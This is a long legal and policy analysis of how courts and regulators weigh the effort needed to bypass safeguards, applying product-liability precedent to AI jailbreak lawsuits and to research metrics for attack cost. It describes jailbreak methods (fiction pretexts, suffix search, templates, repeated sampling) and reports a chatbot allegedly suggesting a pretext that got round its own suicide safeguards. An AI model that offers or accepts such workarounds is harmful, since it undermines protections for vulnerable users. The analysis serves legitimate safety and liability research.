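A different claim survived because a jury might find that the guard had fallen off or that the boy had pulled it off himself. Josue's great-aunt, who had bought the lighter three days earlier, swore that she had not removed it. BIC had tested 5,000 children under five and none had managed to remove a guard, so if a child could pull this one off, the lighter was probably faulty. Whether a bypass counts as easy therefore depends on whom the safeguard is meant to stop. A guard that an adult can remove with pliers may still work well against children.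 An AI developer could likewise say that a filter is meant to stop casual misuse and not experts, though that would be a poor answer on subjects where experts are the main danger.

A federal rule says that a lighter's child-resistant mechanism must "not be easily overridden or deactivated". In 2004 a three-year-old in Kentucky burned himself with a BIC lighter that had lost its guard, and his lawyers argued that anyone could remove that model's guard within seconds using a fork, a knife or a pen. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2009), the federal trial judge, McKinley, let the claim proceed, noting that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which wrote the rule, had expressly declined to say when a guard is "easily deactivated".

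The jury therefore had no number to apply. It heard evidence for nine days, deliberated for two hours and found for BIC. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Cummins v. BIC USA, Inc* (2013). BIC had shown the jury that the commission had dealt with this lighter for years without taking action against it. The court accepted that this did not prove the guard was safe, but said the jury could consider it. A regulator's inaction can thus become evidence for the manufacturer when "easily" is left undefined, even if the regulator never examined whether the safeguard was easy to defeat.

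New York courts also recognise that a safeguard can be too strict. New York Appellate Digest's *Absence of a Safety Device Which Would Reduce the Functionality* reports a ruling on a table saw that lacked an interlock to stop it from running without its guard. The court found no design defect because an interlock would have made the saw unusable for some jobs. An AI filter that blocks nurses as well as poisoners similarly prevents legitimate use.

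### Keys left in the ignition

In the machine cases, the person who defeated the safeguard usually wanted to get work done. A thief's intentions are closer to a jailbreaker's, and American courts have a long line of cases about people who made theft easy.

In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), the D.C. Circuit held a truck's owner responsible after a thief took the truck and injured a pedestrian. The driver had left it unattended in a public alley in Washington, D.C., with the key in the ignition so that a garage attendant could move it inside for the night. A local traffic ordinance prohibited leaving a vehicle this way. According to LexPlug's *Ross v. Hartman*, a summary for law students, the court reasoned that breaking a safety ordinance is negligence, and that when this creates the hazard the ordinance was meant to prevent, someone else's crime does not break the causal link.

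Other courts disagreed or narrowed the rule. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), Mrs Stanley left her car unlocked on a San Francisco street with the key in it, and a thief crashed it into a motorcyclist. The Supreme Court of California ruled for the owners. It accepted that leaving the key there made theft more likely, but reasoned that she could have lent the car to a stranger without being liable for his driving, unless she had reason to think him unfit. Even in Washington, a judge dissenting in *R. W. Claxton, Inc. v. Schaff* (1948) wanted the court to abandon the *Ross* doctrine. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company* (1955), a thief took a truck from a Washington lot and crashed it many hours later in southern Virginia. The theft was just as easy as in *Ross*, but the court found the owner's carelessness too remote from the collision.

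In two other cases, the key was not in the ignition. A court in Chicago found it negligent to leave a Ford truck unguarded in a busy shopping district, locked only with a key that fitted every Ford truck. The lock stopped passers-by but not anyone with the key to another Ford truck, much as a model's refusals may stop most users but not those who have copied a universal jailbreak. But in *Roberts v. Lane* (1955), the court found no authority for requiring a car owner who loses a set of keys to change the ignition lock. Whoever finds the keys can drive off as easily as the thief in *Ross*, but replacing a lock is more trouble than taking a key out of the ignition.

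The general rules are in the American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law (1965), a summary that many American courts follow. Under section 302B, it can be negligent to create an unreasonable risk that someone else will deliberately cause harm, even by committing a crime. People may ordinarily assume that others will obey the criminal law, but under the official commentary, courts should consider how much temptation or opportunity the situation offered, how serious the harm could be, and how burdensome a precaution would have been. An easy bypass is an opportunity, so attacker effort probably fits best in existing doctrine under that factor.

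Under sections 448 and 449, which deal with causation, someone else's deliberate crime normally relieves a careless person of liability, unless that person should have realised that someone was likely to take the opportunity. The crime is also no excuse if its likelihood is what made the conduct careless. Fuchsberg's dissent in *Robinson* cited section 302B for the related rule about handing a dangerous object to someone likely to misuse it, classically a loaded gun to a young boy. The majority in effect answered that Reed-Prentice had supplied a machine with a working safety guard.

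### Spies and hackers

In trade-secret cases, the party with the weak safeguards is the one suing. A company normally has to take reasonable precautions to keep a secret to get legal protection against its theft. In *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), an undisclosed client had two photographers take aerial pictures of a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas. The plant had no roof yet, and DuPont said the pictures would reveal a secret process for making methanol.

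A federal appeals court let DuPont's claim go ahead against the people who had spied on its site from the air. The court said that ordinary fences and roofs might be necessary, but that a company need not guard against every unexpected method of spying. Although the flight took little sophistication and the court dismissed it as a schoolboy's trick, DuPont was not at fault for leaving itself open to it, because a temporary roof over the whole site would have been enormously expensive. The court may have been generous because DuPont was the victim and the spies were the defendants. An AI developer's safeguards protect other people, so a court may be less generous to the developer when a jailbreak harms an innocent stranger.

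In data security, American regulators have concentrated on well-known attacks that are cheap to prevent. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the website of Guess, a clothing company, was open to a common attack in which a visitor inserts database commands into a web request, and that simple, publicly available measures would have stopped it. The FTC accused Guess of misleading customers about its security, but its argument depended on how common the attack was. Guess settled the case.

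The FTC made a broader claim against the hotel group Wyndham, whose systems hackers broke into three times in 2008 and 2009, the first time by repeatedly guessing login details. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Wyndham had allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case continue. The court said the legal question was one of costs and benefits, and thought Wyndham had particularly little excuse for being surprised after the second break-in.

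The EU Court of Justice held in case C-340/21 (2023) that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, which is much the same point the judge made about the baler. Hackers had obtained data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax authority and published it online. But the court required the authority to prove that its security measures were appropriate, whereas an American plaintiff suing for negligence ordinarily has to prove that the defendant's measures were inadequate. Who has the burden of proof could decide a jailbreak case, because the developer has most of the evidence about its safeguards and how it tested them.

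### How far the cases apply to AI

Ease of defeat counted against defendants mainly when it helped show both that they should have expected the bypass and that they could have prevented it with little effort or expense. The owner of the truck in *Ross* only needed the driver to take the key, and the FTC said that Guess could have used free, public advice. Where prevention was expensive or unproven, as with DuPont's roof or the lighter that would stop working without its guard, foreseeability was not enough. *Robinson* does not fit this pattern, since the manufacturer knew about the hole, had cheap fixes available and still won, so it matters how far developers can rely on that case.

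A developer would stress the court's phrase "consciously bypassing built-in safety features", which fits jailbreaking well. But the defence covers products that someone has substantially altered after sale, and a person who jailbreaks a hosted model only enters text, as every other user does. The safeguard fails as the developer supplied it, which makes the case look more like *Hoover*. The court in *Robinson* also judged the machine as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, and a hosted model stays under the developer's control. Open-weight models are closer to the moulding machine, because retraining a model to remove its refusals alters the product, as cutting a hole in the machine's gate did. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to impose strict liability for dangerous objects once the manufacturer has given up control of them, which would also favour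 developers that release weights.

Repeated attempts are also easier against a chatbot than against a machine guard or a car lock. Plastic Jewel had to damage a $28,000 machine that it owned, and a car thief risks being seen at every door he tries. Someone attacking a chatbot can often try again without such a loss or risk, at least until the developer notices and closes the account. Suppose a safeguard fails at random once in 1,000 attempts. That record might be respectable for a guard on a factory machine, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a model has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then post the successful prompt for others to copy. The password guessing at Wyndham is the nearest precedent, and the usual defence against it is to limit the number of guesses.

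Developers can also repair a hosted model after release, which Reed-Prentice could not easily do for a machine in someone else's factory. New York law already gives some weight to what a manufacturer can do after a sale. The U.S. District Court, E.D. New York, explained in the baler case that a manufacturer may have to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale. It may also have to warn them against removing a guard, even when *Robinson* protects it from a design claim. The state's highest court reasoned in a 1998 case about a meat grinder that designing against every future modification is virtually impossible, but a warning is sometimes cheap and easy.

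The same reasoning would demand more of an AI developer. The car owner in *Roberts* did not have to replace a lock after losing the keys, but a developer that finds a working jailbreak on a public forum can often change the filter for all its users at once. For a hosted model, it would therefore make more sense to judge the safeguards as they stood on the day of the attack, given what the developer had learned by then, than as they stood at release.

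## How have courts and lawmakers treated AI safeguards that users got around?

Claimants and AI developers already argue in court about how hard it was to get a model to produce the disputed output. A Munich court relied on the simplicity of the prompts when deciding who was responsible, though the case concerned copyright rather than physical harm. In the American suits, the arguments about effort are still mostly allegations. Lawmakers have begun to require robust safeguards or to propose liability for unreasonable designs, but the main texts do not specify how hard the safeguards should be to bypass.

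### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, pleads negligence and strict product liability, among other claims.

The lawyers allege that the bypass took one short message and that ChatGPT had suggested it. ChatGPT had offered to help with a question about suicide if Adam was asking as a writer, adding that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked for something more specific, it first resisted and gave him crisis resources, but answered in detail after he replied that he was creating a character. If this is right, the discovery effort was close to zero, because the product supplied the way around its own safeguard. The lawyers also describe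 many exchanges in which Adam asked directly and ChatGPT answered, sometimes with a brief mention of where to find help, so there was hardly anything to get around.

Much of the complaint is about what OpenAI knew and could have done. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The lawyers say OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet nobody stepped in.

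The family also alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. A precaution that a company already uses elsewhere is an obvious candidate for a safer alternative design. But wrongly ending a conversation about suicide may turn away someone who is looking for help, which is a more serious mistake than wrongly blocking a song lyric. OpenAI could argue that its softer approach was a reasonable response to that risk. The family would presumably answer that Adam's messages had long since stopped being ambiguous.

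OpenAI filed its response in November 2025, arguing that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" caused or contributed to the harm (quoted in PC Gamer). The company cited terms of use that forbid users to bypass protective measures or use ChatGPT for self-harm, and that require teenagers to have a parent's consent (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*), and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past those warnings (The Decoder).

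The family measures what it took to overcome a refusal, while OpenAI counts how often its product gave a warning. Even a hundred warnings may do very little to stop a user if the answer comes with each one, or after the user types one more sentence. OpenAI's account would be considerably stronger if Adam had to keep inventing new pretexts because the old ones stopped working. The full transcripts should show which happened, but OpenAI filed them under seal.

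Nor do nine months of use necessarily amount to nine months of effort. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Long conversations are a normal way to use ChatGPT, and a user who gets through because the safeguards weaken over time has not needed any particular skill. (Whether it makes sense to treat a distressed teenager as an attacker at all is a separate problem.)

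The hardest part of OpenAI's defence will probably be proving that the misuse was "unforeseeable". A company usually forbids users to bypass its safeguards because it expects some of them to try. If the misuse was foreseeable, OpenAI cannot use it as a complete defence to the design claims. But it also pleaded that Adam's misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part", so it can still argue that a jury should reduce its share of the blame.

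These claims about Adam's effort are not court findings. Many related suits against OpenAI are now in a single coordinated proceeding in the California courts, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October 2026.

OpenAI has a different defence in a federal suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI wants the case dismissed, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. This defence does not require the user to have bypassed a safeguard. Even an excellent safeguard has little to detect if nothing the user types reveals a plan. The defence would be much harder to make in *Raine*,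 where the family alleges that OpenAI's own system detected the danger hundreds of times.

### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

In the copyright cases, the claimants did the prompting themselves to collect evidence. OpenAI trains its models not to reproduce long passages of their training data, so getting them to do so is a kind of bypass, though the output is a newspaper article or a song lyric, not something dangerous.

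The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. Two months later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the newspaper of paying someone to hack its products. OpenAI said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that no normal user would use. The Times's lawyers replied that they had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, they had prompted ChatGPT with the first few words or sentences of Times articles.

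Both accounts could be true. Pasting in an article's opening sentence takes no skill, but finding the articles and wordings that make the model continue with the original text might take thousands of tries. OpenAI's figure would then describe the effort of finding a prompt that works, while the Times's description of its prompts is closer to the effort of reusing one. Which effort matters depends on the claim. One reliable example may be enough to show that the model contains copies of the articles, however long it took to find. But if the claim is that readers use ChatGPT as a free substitute for a subscription, the tens of thousands of attempts are good evidence for OpenAI, since hardly anyone would go to that trouble to read the news.

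In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the Times and other newspapers pursue a claim for contributory infringement, which would make OpenAI answerable for copying by its users. The claim depends partly on what OpenAI knew or had reason to know about that copying. According to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025), Stein relied on examples of infringing output (hundreds of pages from the Times and dozens of instances from the Daily News) and on allegations that infringement by AI users had been "widely publicized". He dismissed a separate claim for unfair competition by misappropriation.

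A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Stein therefore did not have to determine how many attempts the Times had made or whether they amounted to hacking. His ruling suggests that a developer will struggle to end a case early by arguing that the claimant tried very hard to get around its safeguards, because effort is a factual dispute that has to wait for the evidence.

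The courts later merged the Times case into a group of roughly a dozen for pretrial proceedings. In October 2025, Stein allowed a claim by book authors to continue, based on two ChatGPT outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights*, 2025). That December, he dismissed some of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims and kept others (Stein, *In re OpenAI*, 2025). These rulings, too, decided which claims could proceed and left the hacking accusation unresolved.

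### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), addresses user effort more directly than any of the American rulings above.

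GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a particular verse. They turned off web search, so the lyrics had to come from the model. In some tests, they used a customised version of ChatGPT that they had labelled an expert in song lyrics. OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs by testing the prompts several times and by using this label to make the model less neutral.

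The judges nevertheless described the prompts as simple and relied on that simplicity for two purposes. The first was to establish that OpenAI's models had stored the lyrics, which OpenAI denied. The court reasoned that when a simple question produces a recognisable copy of a song from the training data, the model must have memorised it. A prompt that already contained most of the lyrics would have been much weaker evidence, because the words might have come from the user.

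The second issue was who was responsible for the output. Under German law, the person who makes an unlawful copy is the one who has control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). OpenAI said that this was the user, since ChatGPT produces nothing until somebody types a prompt. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run the training, while the prompts had not dictated any of the content. It held that merely triggering a copy did not make the user the person who made it. "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this," the court said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025).

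The judges added that an operator might lose this control to a user who provokes the output, but they did not need to decide the point because the prompts in this case were simple. Developers may well cite this tentative remark in later cases. The court did not define provocation or specify a number of attempts. A simple question does not qualify and a prompt that dictates the answer presumably does, but most jailbreaks fall somewhere between the two. A one-line roleplay request, for example, is short and easy to write, yet the user is plainly trying to manipulate the model.

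This is the argument from control in legal form, and it works as a threshold for deciding whether the operator or the user made the copy. The court did not use effort to measure how careful OpenAI had been. It acknowledged that researchers had not yet found a complete way to prevent such outputs, but still ruled against OpenAI. GEMA could get an injunction without proving carelessness, but it had to show fault to get damages, and the court found OpenAI at least negligent. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court noted that OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised training data.

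A finding that users had provoked the output would have helped OpenAI with only part of the case, because the court also held that storing the lyrics inside the model was unlawful copying, regardless of what users prompted. Dangerous output has no obvious equivalent to that storage violation. A chemistry textbook is legal to own, and a developer does not normally harm anyone just because its model could explain how to make a poison.

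The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered the company to disclose its revenue from the infringements. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an online case summary, lists it as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

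### A hundred and seventy-six identical prompts

The same Munich court dealt with much more persistent prompting in GEMA's case against Suno, an AI service that generates songs. According to the judgment of 31 July 2026 (LG München I, 2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, and let Suno generate the melody. They repeated the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA then chose the recording that showed the infringement most vividly.

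GEMA argued that this was not provocation. It said the lyrics fixed only the stress on the syllables, and that many people on public forums described entering real lyrics in the same way. It also said its other attempts had produced infringing songs too. The court's order against Suno covers the recordings GEMA submitted, so the repetition did not defeat the claim. The ruling was not final when the court announced it, and Suno can still challenge it.

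Making many attempts can cost very little. Suno produces two recordings for each prompt, so 176 prompts yield 352 recordings, and its $10 monthly subscription covers 500. All 338 prompts for the six songs would yield 676 recordings, well within the $30 subscription. The labor of listening to them would probably cost more than the subscription, but it takes no technical skill. Most of GEMA's 176 attempts just repeated the same step, but a court that heard only the number might imagine a determined attack.

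Rare failures also add up across many users. Suppose, contrary to GEMA's account, that only one of the 352 recordings was infringing. Suno had more than 10 million users by May 2024. If one in a thousand of them entered the lyrics of a similar song once, they would generate 20,000 recordings, two each, and about 57 would infringe at that rate. No user would have made any special effort. The number of attempts in a claimant's test is a poor guide to how often the output appears in normal use unless the court also knows how many people use the product and what they ask it for.

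The three copyright cases also show why counting attempts is not enough, because the users supplied different amounts of the protected work. GEMA gave ChatGPT a song's title and got the lyrics. The Times gave it the opening of an article and got more of the article. With Suno, GEMA supplied all the lyrics but complained about the music. A user who supplies more of the output has a better claim to be its author, however many attempts it took. The same comparison could be useful for jailbreaks. Someone who knows most of a dangerous procedure and gets a model to fill in one step has contributed more than someone who uses a false pretext to get the whole procedure, although the request for one step may have been quicker to write.

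### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The eight states use the same outside lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Florida's attorney general had filed a similar *Complaint* (2026) in Highlands County in June.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The attorneys general allege, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and gave dangerous medical advice. They cite some easily circumvented guardrails as one sign that the company's safety was a façade. They also cite whistleblowers, insufficient testing before releases and an unfulfilled promise to devote more of the company's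 computing power to safety research.

The states can use the ease of a bypass to show that a statement to parents was false, much as the Federal Trade Commission relied on weak security in its case against Guess. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Raine*, the states do not have to fit it into a theory about who caused a particular death. An easy bypass is good evidence because a parent who hears that a product is safe for teenagers would not expect a teenager to get around its safeguards with one sentence. A bypass that took an expert several weeks would hardly contradict the same statement.

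But a deception claim depends on what the company promised. A developer that made no promises would be much less exposed, even if its safeguards were equally weak and its product just as dangerous. Deception claims also give developers a reason to describe their safeguards cautiously, which helps parents who read the descriptions but does little for anyone else.

These cases are at an early stage, and the claims that safeguards were easy to get around are still only allegations. Because the eight states and Florida sued separately, nine state courts may consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions.

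### Robustness in the European Union's code

European regulators have come closest to writing a rule about jailbreaks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to adopt safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or retraining, and to take into account how they release the model.

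The code does not attach a number of hours, dollars or attempts to the key word, "sufficiently". Signatories instead define their own risk levels and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. This resembles a sliding scale, but two developers could also set quite different standards for the same danger, and a regulator would have to judge whether each explanation was good enough.

The code is more specific about theft of a model's weights. Each signatory must state which kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop, including outsiders not working for a government and the company's own insiders. This standard is based on the attacker's sophistication and resources, though it still doesn't specify how much an attacker would have to spend. If the drafters had required the same statement for jailbreaks, a developer would have to say in advance whether its filters were meant to stop a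 curious teenager, a professional criminal or an expert in the dangerous subject, and a court could later compare the attack with that description.

A developer that violates the code does not automatically owe compensation to an injured person, because the code is regulatory and does not govern compensation. It could still serve as evidence of industry practice in an American negligence case, for example against a developer that released a model without testing it against known jailbreaks. It would be less helpful in a dispute over whether a particular safeguard should have withstood two hours of attack or two weeks.

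### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would settle whether product liability law covers AI models by classifying AI systems as products. It would also let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failures.

For design claims, the bill uses the familiar concepts of foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative design. It does not specify how easy a bypass must be before a developer is at fault, so a jury in a jailbreak case would face the same questions about foreseeability and cost as under existing law.

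## How can the effort behind a bypass be measured?

Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the European code specifies how hard a bypass should be, and anyone setting that standard would first have to choose a unit. Researchers have measured effort in attempts, computation, dollars and hours of expert work. They have also described, less precisely, the skill and access that an attack requires. Even when effort is measured in dollars, estimates for the same model and subject area differ by a factor of 40 depending on how one defines the cost.

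### Why a success rate hides effort

Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate, which is usually the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt worked, not the share of all attempts that worked. The rate can therefore rise just because a study allows more attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found an example of this in an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. An attack using an optimised suffix succeeded on 31% of requests, while one that varied the settings controlling how randomly the model chooses its words succeeded on 89%. But the suffix attack got one answer per request, while the other got 392 (eight at each of 49 settings).

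Suppose that an attack works 1% of the time and that each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that 392 attempts all fail is 0.99^392, or about 2%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 98%. The same attack on the same model therefore scores 1% if the tester tries once and about 98% if the tester tries 392 times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that 90 attempts would give a score of about 60%.

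Persistence can even make up for having no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 a set of plain requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random, and got at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% against the same model, though with a somewhat different way of judging success. (Some of the requests were fairly innocent, such as one about using adult dating apps, so neither figure says much about real danger.)

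The 98% calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance. If one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but 392 attempts at each will succeed only on that one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability of success when predicting the result of many attempts. A court that heard only the average could not tell whether repeated attempts would defeat the safeguard.

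Some attackers also need an attack to work more than once, such as those who need help with every step of a long procedure rather than a single phishing email. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to work at least once in ten attempts, but has only about a 35% chance of working all ten times.

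### Attempts

The simplest remedy is to report the number of attempts alongside the success rate. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model and records how many requests the attack has succeeded on at each point up to that maximum. Each answer counts as one call, even if a single prompt returns several. By that rule, GEMA's 176 prompts to Suno, which returned two answers each, count as 352 attempts.

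The maximum number of calls allowed can change which attack looks stronger. Against a small Llama model, an attack that used a second AI model to refine its prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random variations of the same request. After 100 calls, the random variations had succeeded on 96.0% and the refined prompts on 91.5%.

He and colleagues give three reasons for counting queries. Everyone who attacks a hosted model has to query it, whatever method they use. Providers limit how many queries a user can send and may suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious ones. Outsiders can also count queries, but they generally cannot see how much computation a closed model uses. A court may also be able to get the number of attempts from the developer's own logs.

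A count of attempts leaves out whatever the attacker did before contacting the target. In the *Fair ASR* tests, the attack that needed the fewest calls averaged 3.9 per request and succeeded on 98.7% of requests across five models. It did this partly by having a second model rewrite each prompt, often several times, before the target saw it, so the count excludes most of the work. An attacker who pastes in a template from a forum might also need four attempts, with no preparation.

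Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine attempts and success in one ratio:

**effort per successful jailbreak = average budget spent per request ÷ attack success rate**

The average includes the effort spent on requests that never worked. In one test by Miah and colleagues, an automated attacker could try each request up to ten times. Against an ordinary Llama model, it used 3.5 attempts per request on average and succeeded on 90.8% of requests, or about 3.9 attempts per success. After the model was trained to look for signs of manipulation, the attacker used 8.0 attempts on average and succeeded on 38.3%, or about 21 attempts per success. By this measure, the defence made a jailbreak roughly five times as hard.

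The ratio solves the problem in the 1% example. An attacker who stops at the first success and gives up after 392 attempts makes about 98 attempts on average and succeeds 98% of the time, so the ratio is 100. An attacker who gives up after ten makes about 9.6 attempts on average and succeeds 9.6% of the time, so the ratio is also 100.

This works only if all requests are equally hard. Suppose half of them work at the first attempt and the other half never work. A tester who gives up on each request after ten attempts gets a ratio of 11, and one who gives up after 100 gets a ratio of 101, although the safeguards are identical. The second ratio is higher only because the tester spent more attempts on requests that never work. A developer could therefore make its safeguards look stronger by choosing a more patient tester.

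Miah and colleagues also divide the effort against a defended model by the effort against the same model without the defence. For their own defence, this ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122 across seven attacks. The 122 comes from an attack that succeeded on two of 120 requests (1.7%), and one more success would have cut the ratio by about a third. The unit of effort also varies between attacks, including turns in a conversation, separate attempts and rounds of an automated search. These units cancel in the ratio, but an attacker may find it much easier to double the length of a conversation than the number of conversations.

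### Computation

Counting computation includes the preparation that counting attempts leaves out. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where analysts have long rated systems by the computation needed to break them. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. A TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

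A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Some methods also work backwards through the model to calculate how to change a prompt, and this extra step takes about twice as many operations as processing the text. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations for the target model, any second model that writes prompts, and the model that judges whether each answer is harmful.

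They then draw a risk-compute curve. They run an attack on 200 harmful requests for up to ten steps each, stopping on a request once the attack succeeds. After each step, they plot the average compute used per request so far against the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. The compute to 50% risk is the average compute per request when the curve first reaches 50%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, were as follows.

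| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Computation to break half the requests | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

The most sophisticated attack, the suffix search, used the most computation and succeeded least often. It evaluates 128 possible changes at every step, while the template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made formats. If someone had broken this model with an optimised suffix, its developer could truthfully have called the attack sophisticated. But the template attack was the easiest one that would have worked, and it needed only about a seventeenth of the computation to reach the halfway point.

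The suffix search may do better than 73% if it runs for longer. The older study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined ran it for 500 steps instead of ten. A longer run would also use more resources, so it would probably not change which attack used the fewest.

Computation is also an imperfect measure of the attacker's effort, partly because it rises with the size of the target model. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for the suffix search and nearly threefold for templates. But the largest model was about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each step of the search took about 15 times as much compute. Much of the 20-fold increase would have happened even if the larger model's safeguards had been no harder to bypass, so a developer should not get credit for careful safeguards merely because attacking a bigger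 model takes more compute.

The 50% threshold can also mislead. Against one version of another model, Tulu 3, the rewriting attack succeeded on 42% of requests within ten steps. Because it never reached 50%, the compute to 50% risk is recorded as infinite, although few people would call that model secure. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report the average risk gained per unit of computation, which avoids this problem, but the full curve shows more than either number.

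The amounts of computation are also small in absolute terms. For most of the models, testing the suffix search on all 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, each request costs at most ten cents, so even a seventeenfold difference in computation would deter hardly anyone.

Computation also leaves out human work, so devising the eight templates counts as zero FLOPs. It leaves out the risk of getting caught too, since a search on the attacker's own computer and thousands of queries to a hosted model could use the same amount of computation despite carrying different risks. He and colleagues object to a single total for this reason and report calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own model.

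### Dollars

A jury would understand dollars more easily than TFLOPs, and a dollar figure can in principle cover several kinds of effort. But a dollar estimate depends on assumptions about what the attacker does. Timm and colleagues give the most detailed estimate so far in an appendix to the AI Security Leaderboard report. They estimate the cost to jailbreak, meaning what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

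Their imagined attacker has a large pool of candidate jailbreaks and works through it in random order. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight harmful requests and discards it if it works on fewer than four. If it passes, the attacker keeps testing until it has faced 103 requests, and accepts it if it works on at least 75% of them. The search ends with the first candidate accepted. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

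**cost to jailbreak = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates**

The price per attempt is what the developer charges through its API for the text the attacker sends and receives. The average number of attempts per candidate depends on the share of candidates that survive the first test. If a fifth do, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 95, or 27 attempts. The figure of 103 is the result of a standard statistical calculation of the fewest requests that would usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

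The number of candidates an attacker must try depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 20 would pass both tests, the attacker would try 20 on average. The search would take 540 attempts and cost $54 at a hypothetical price of ten cents per attempt.

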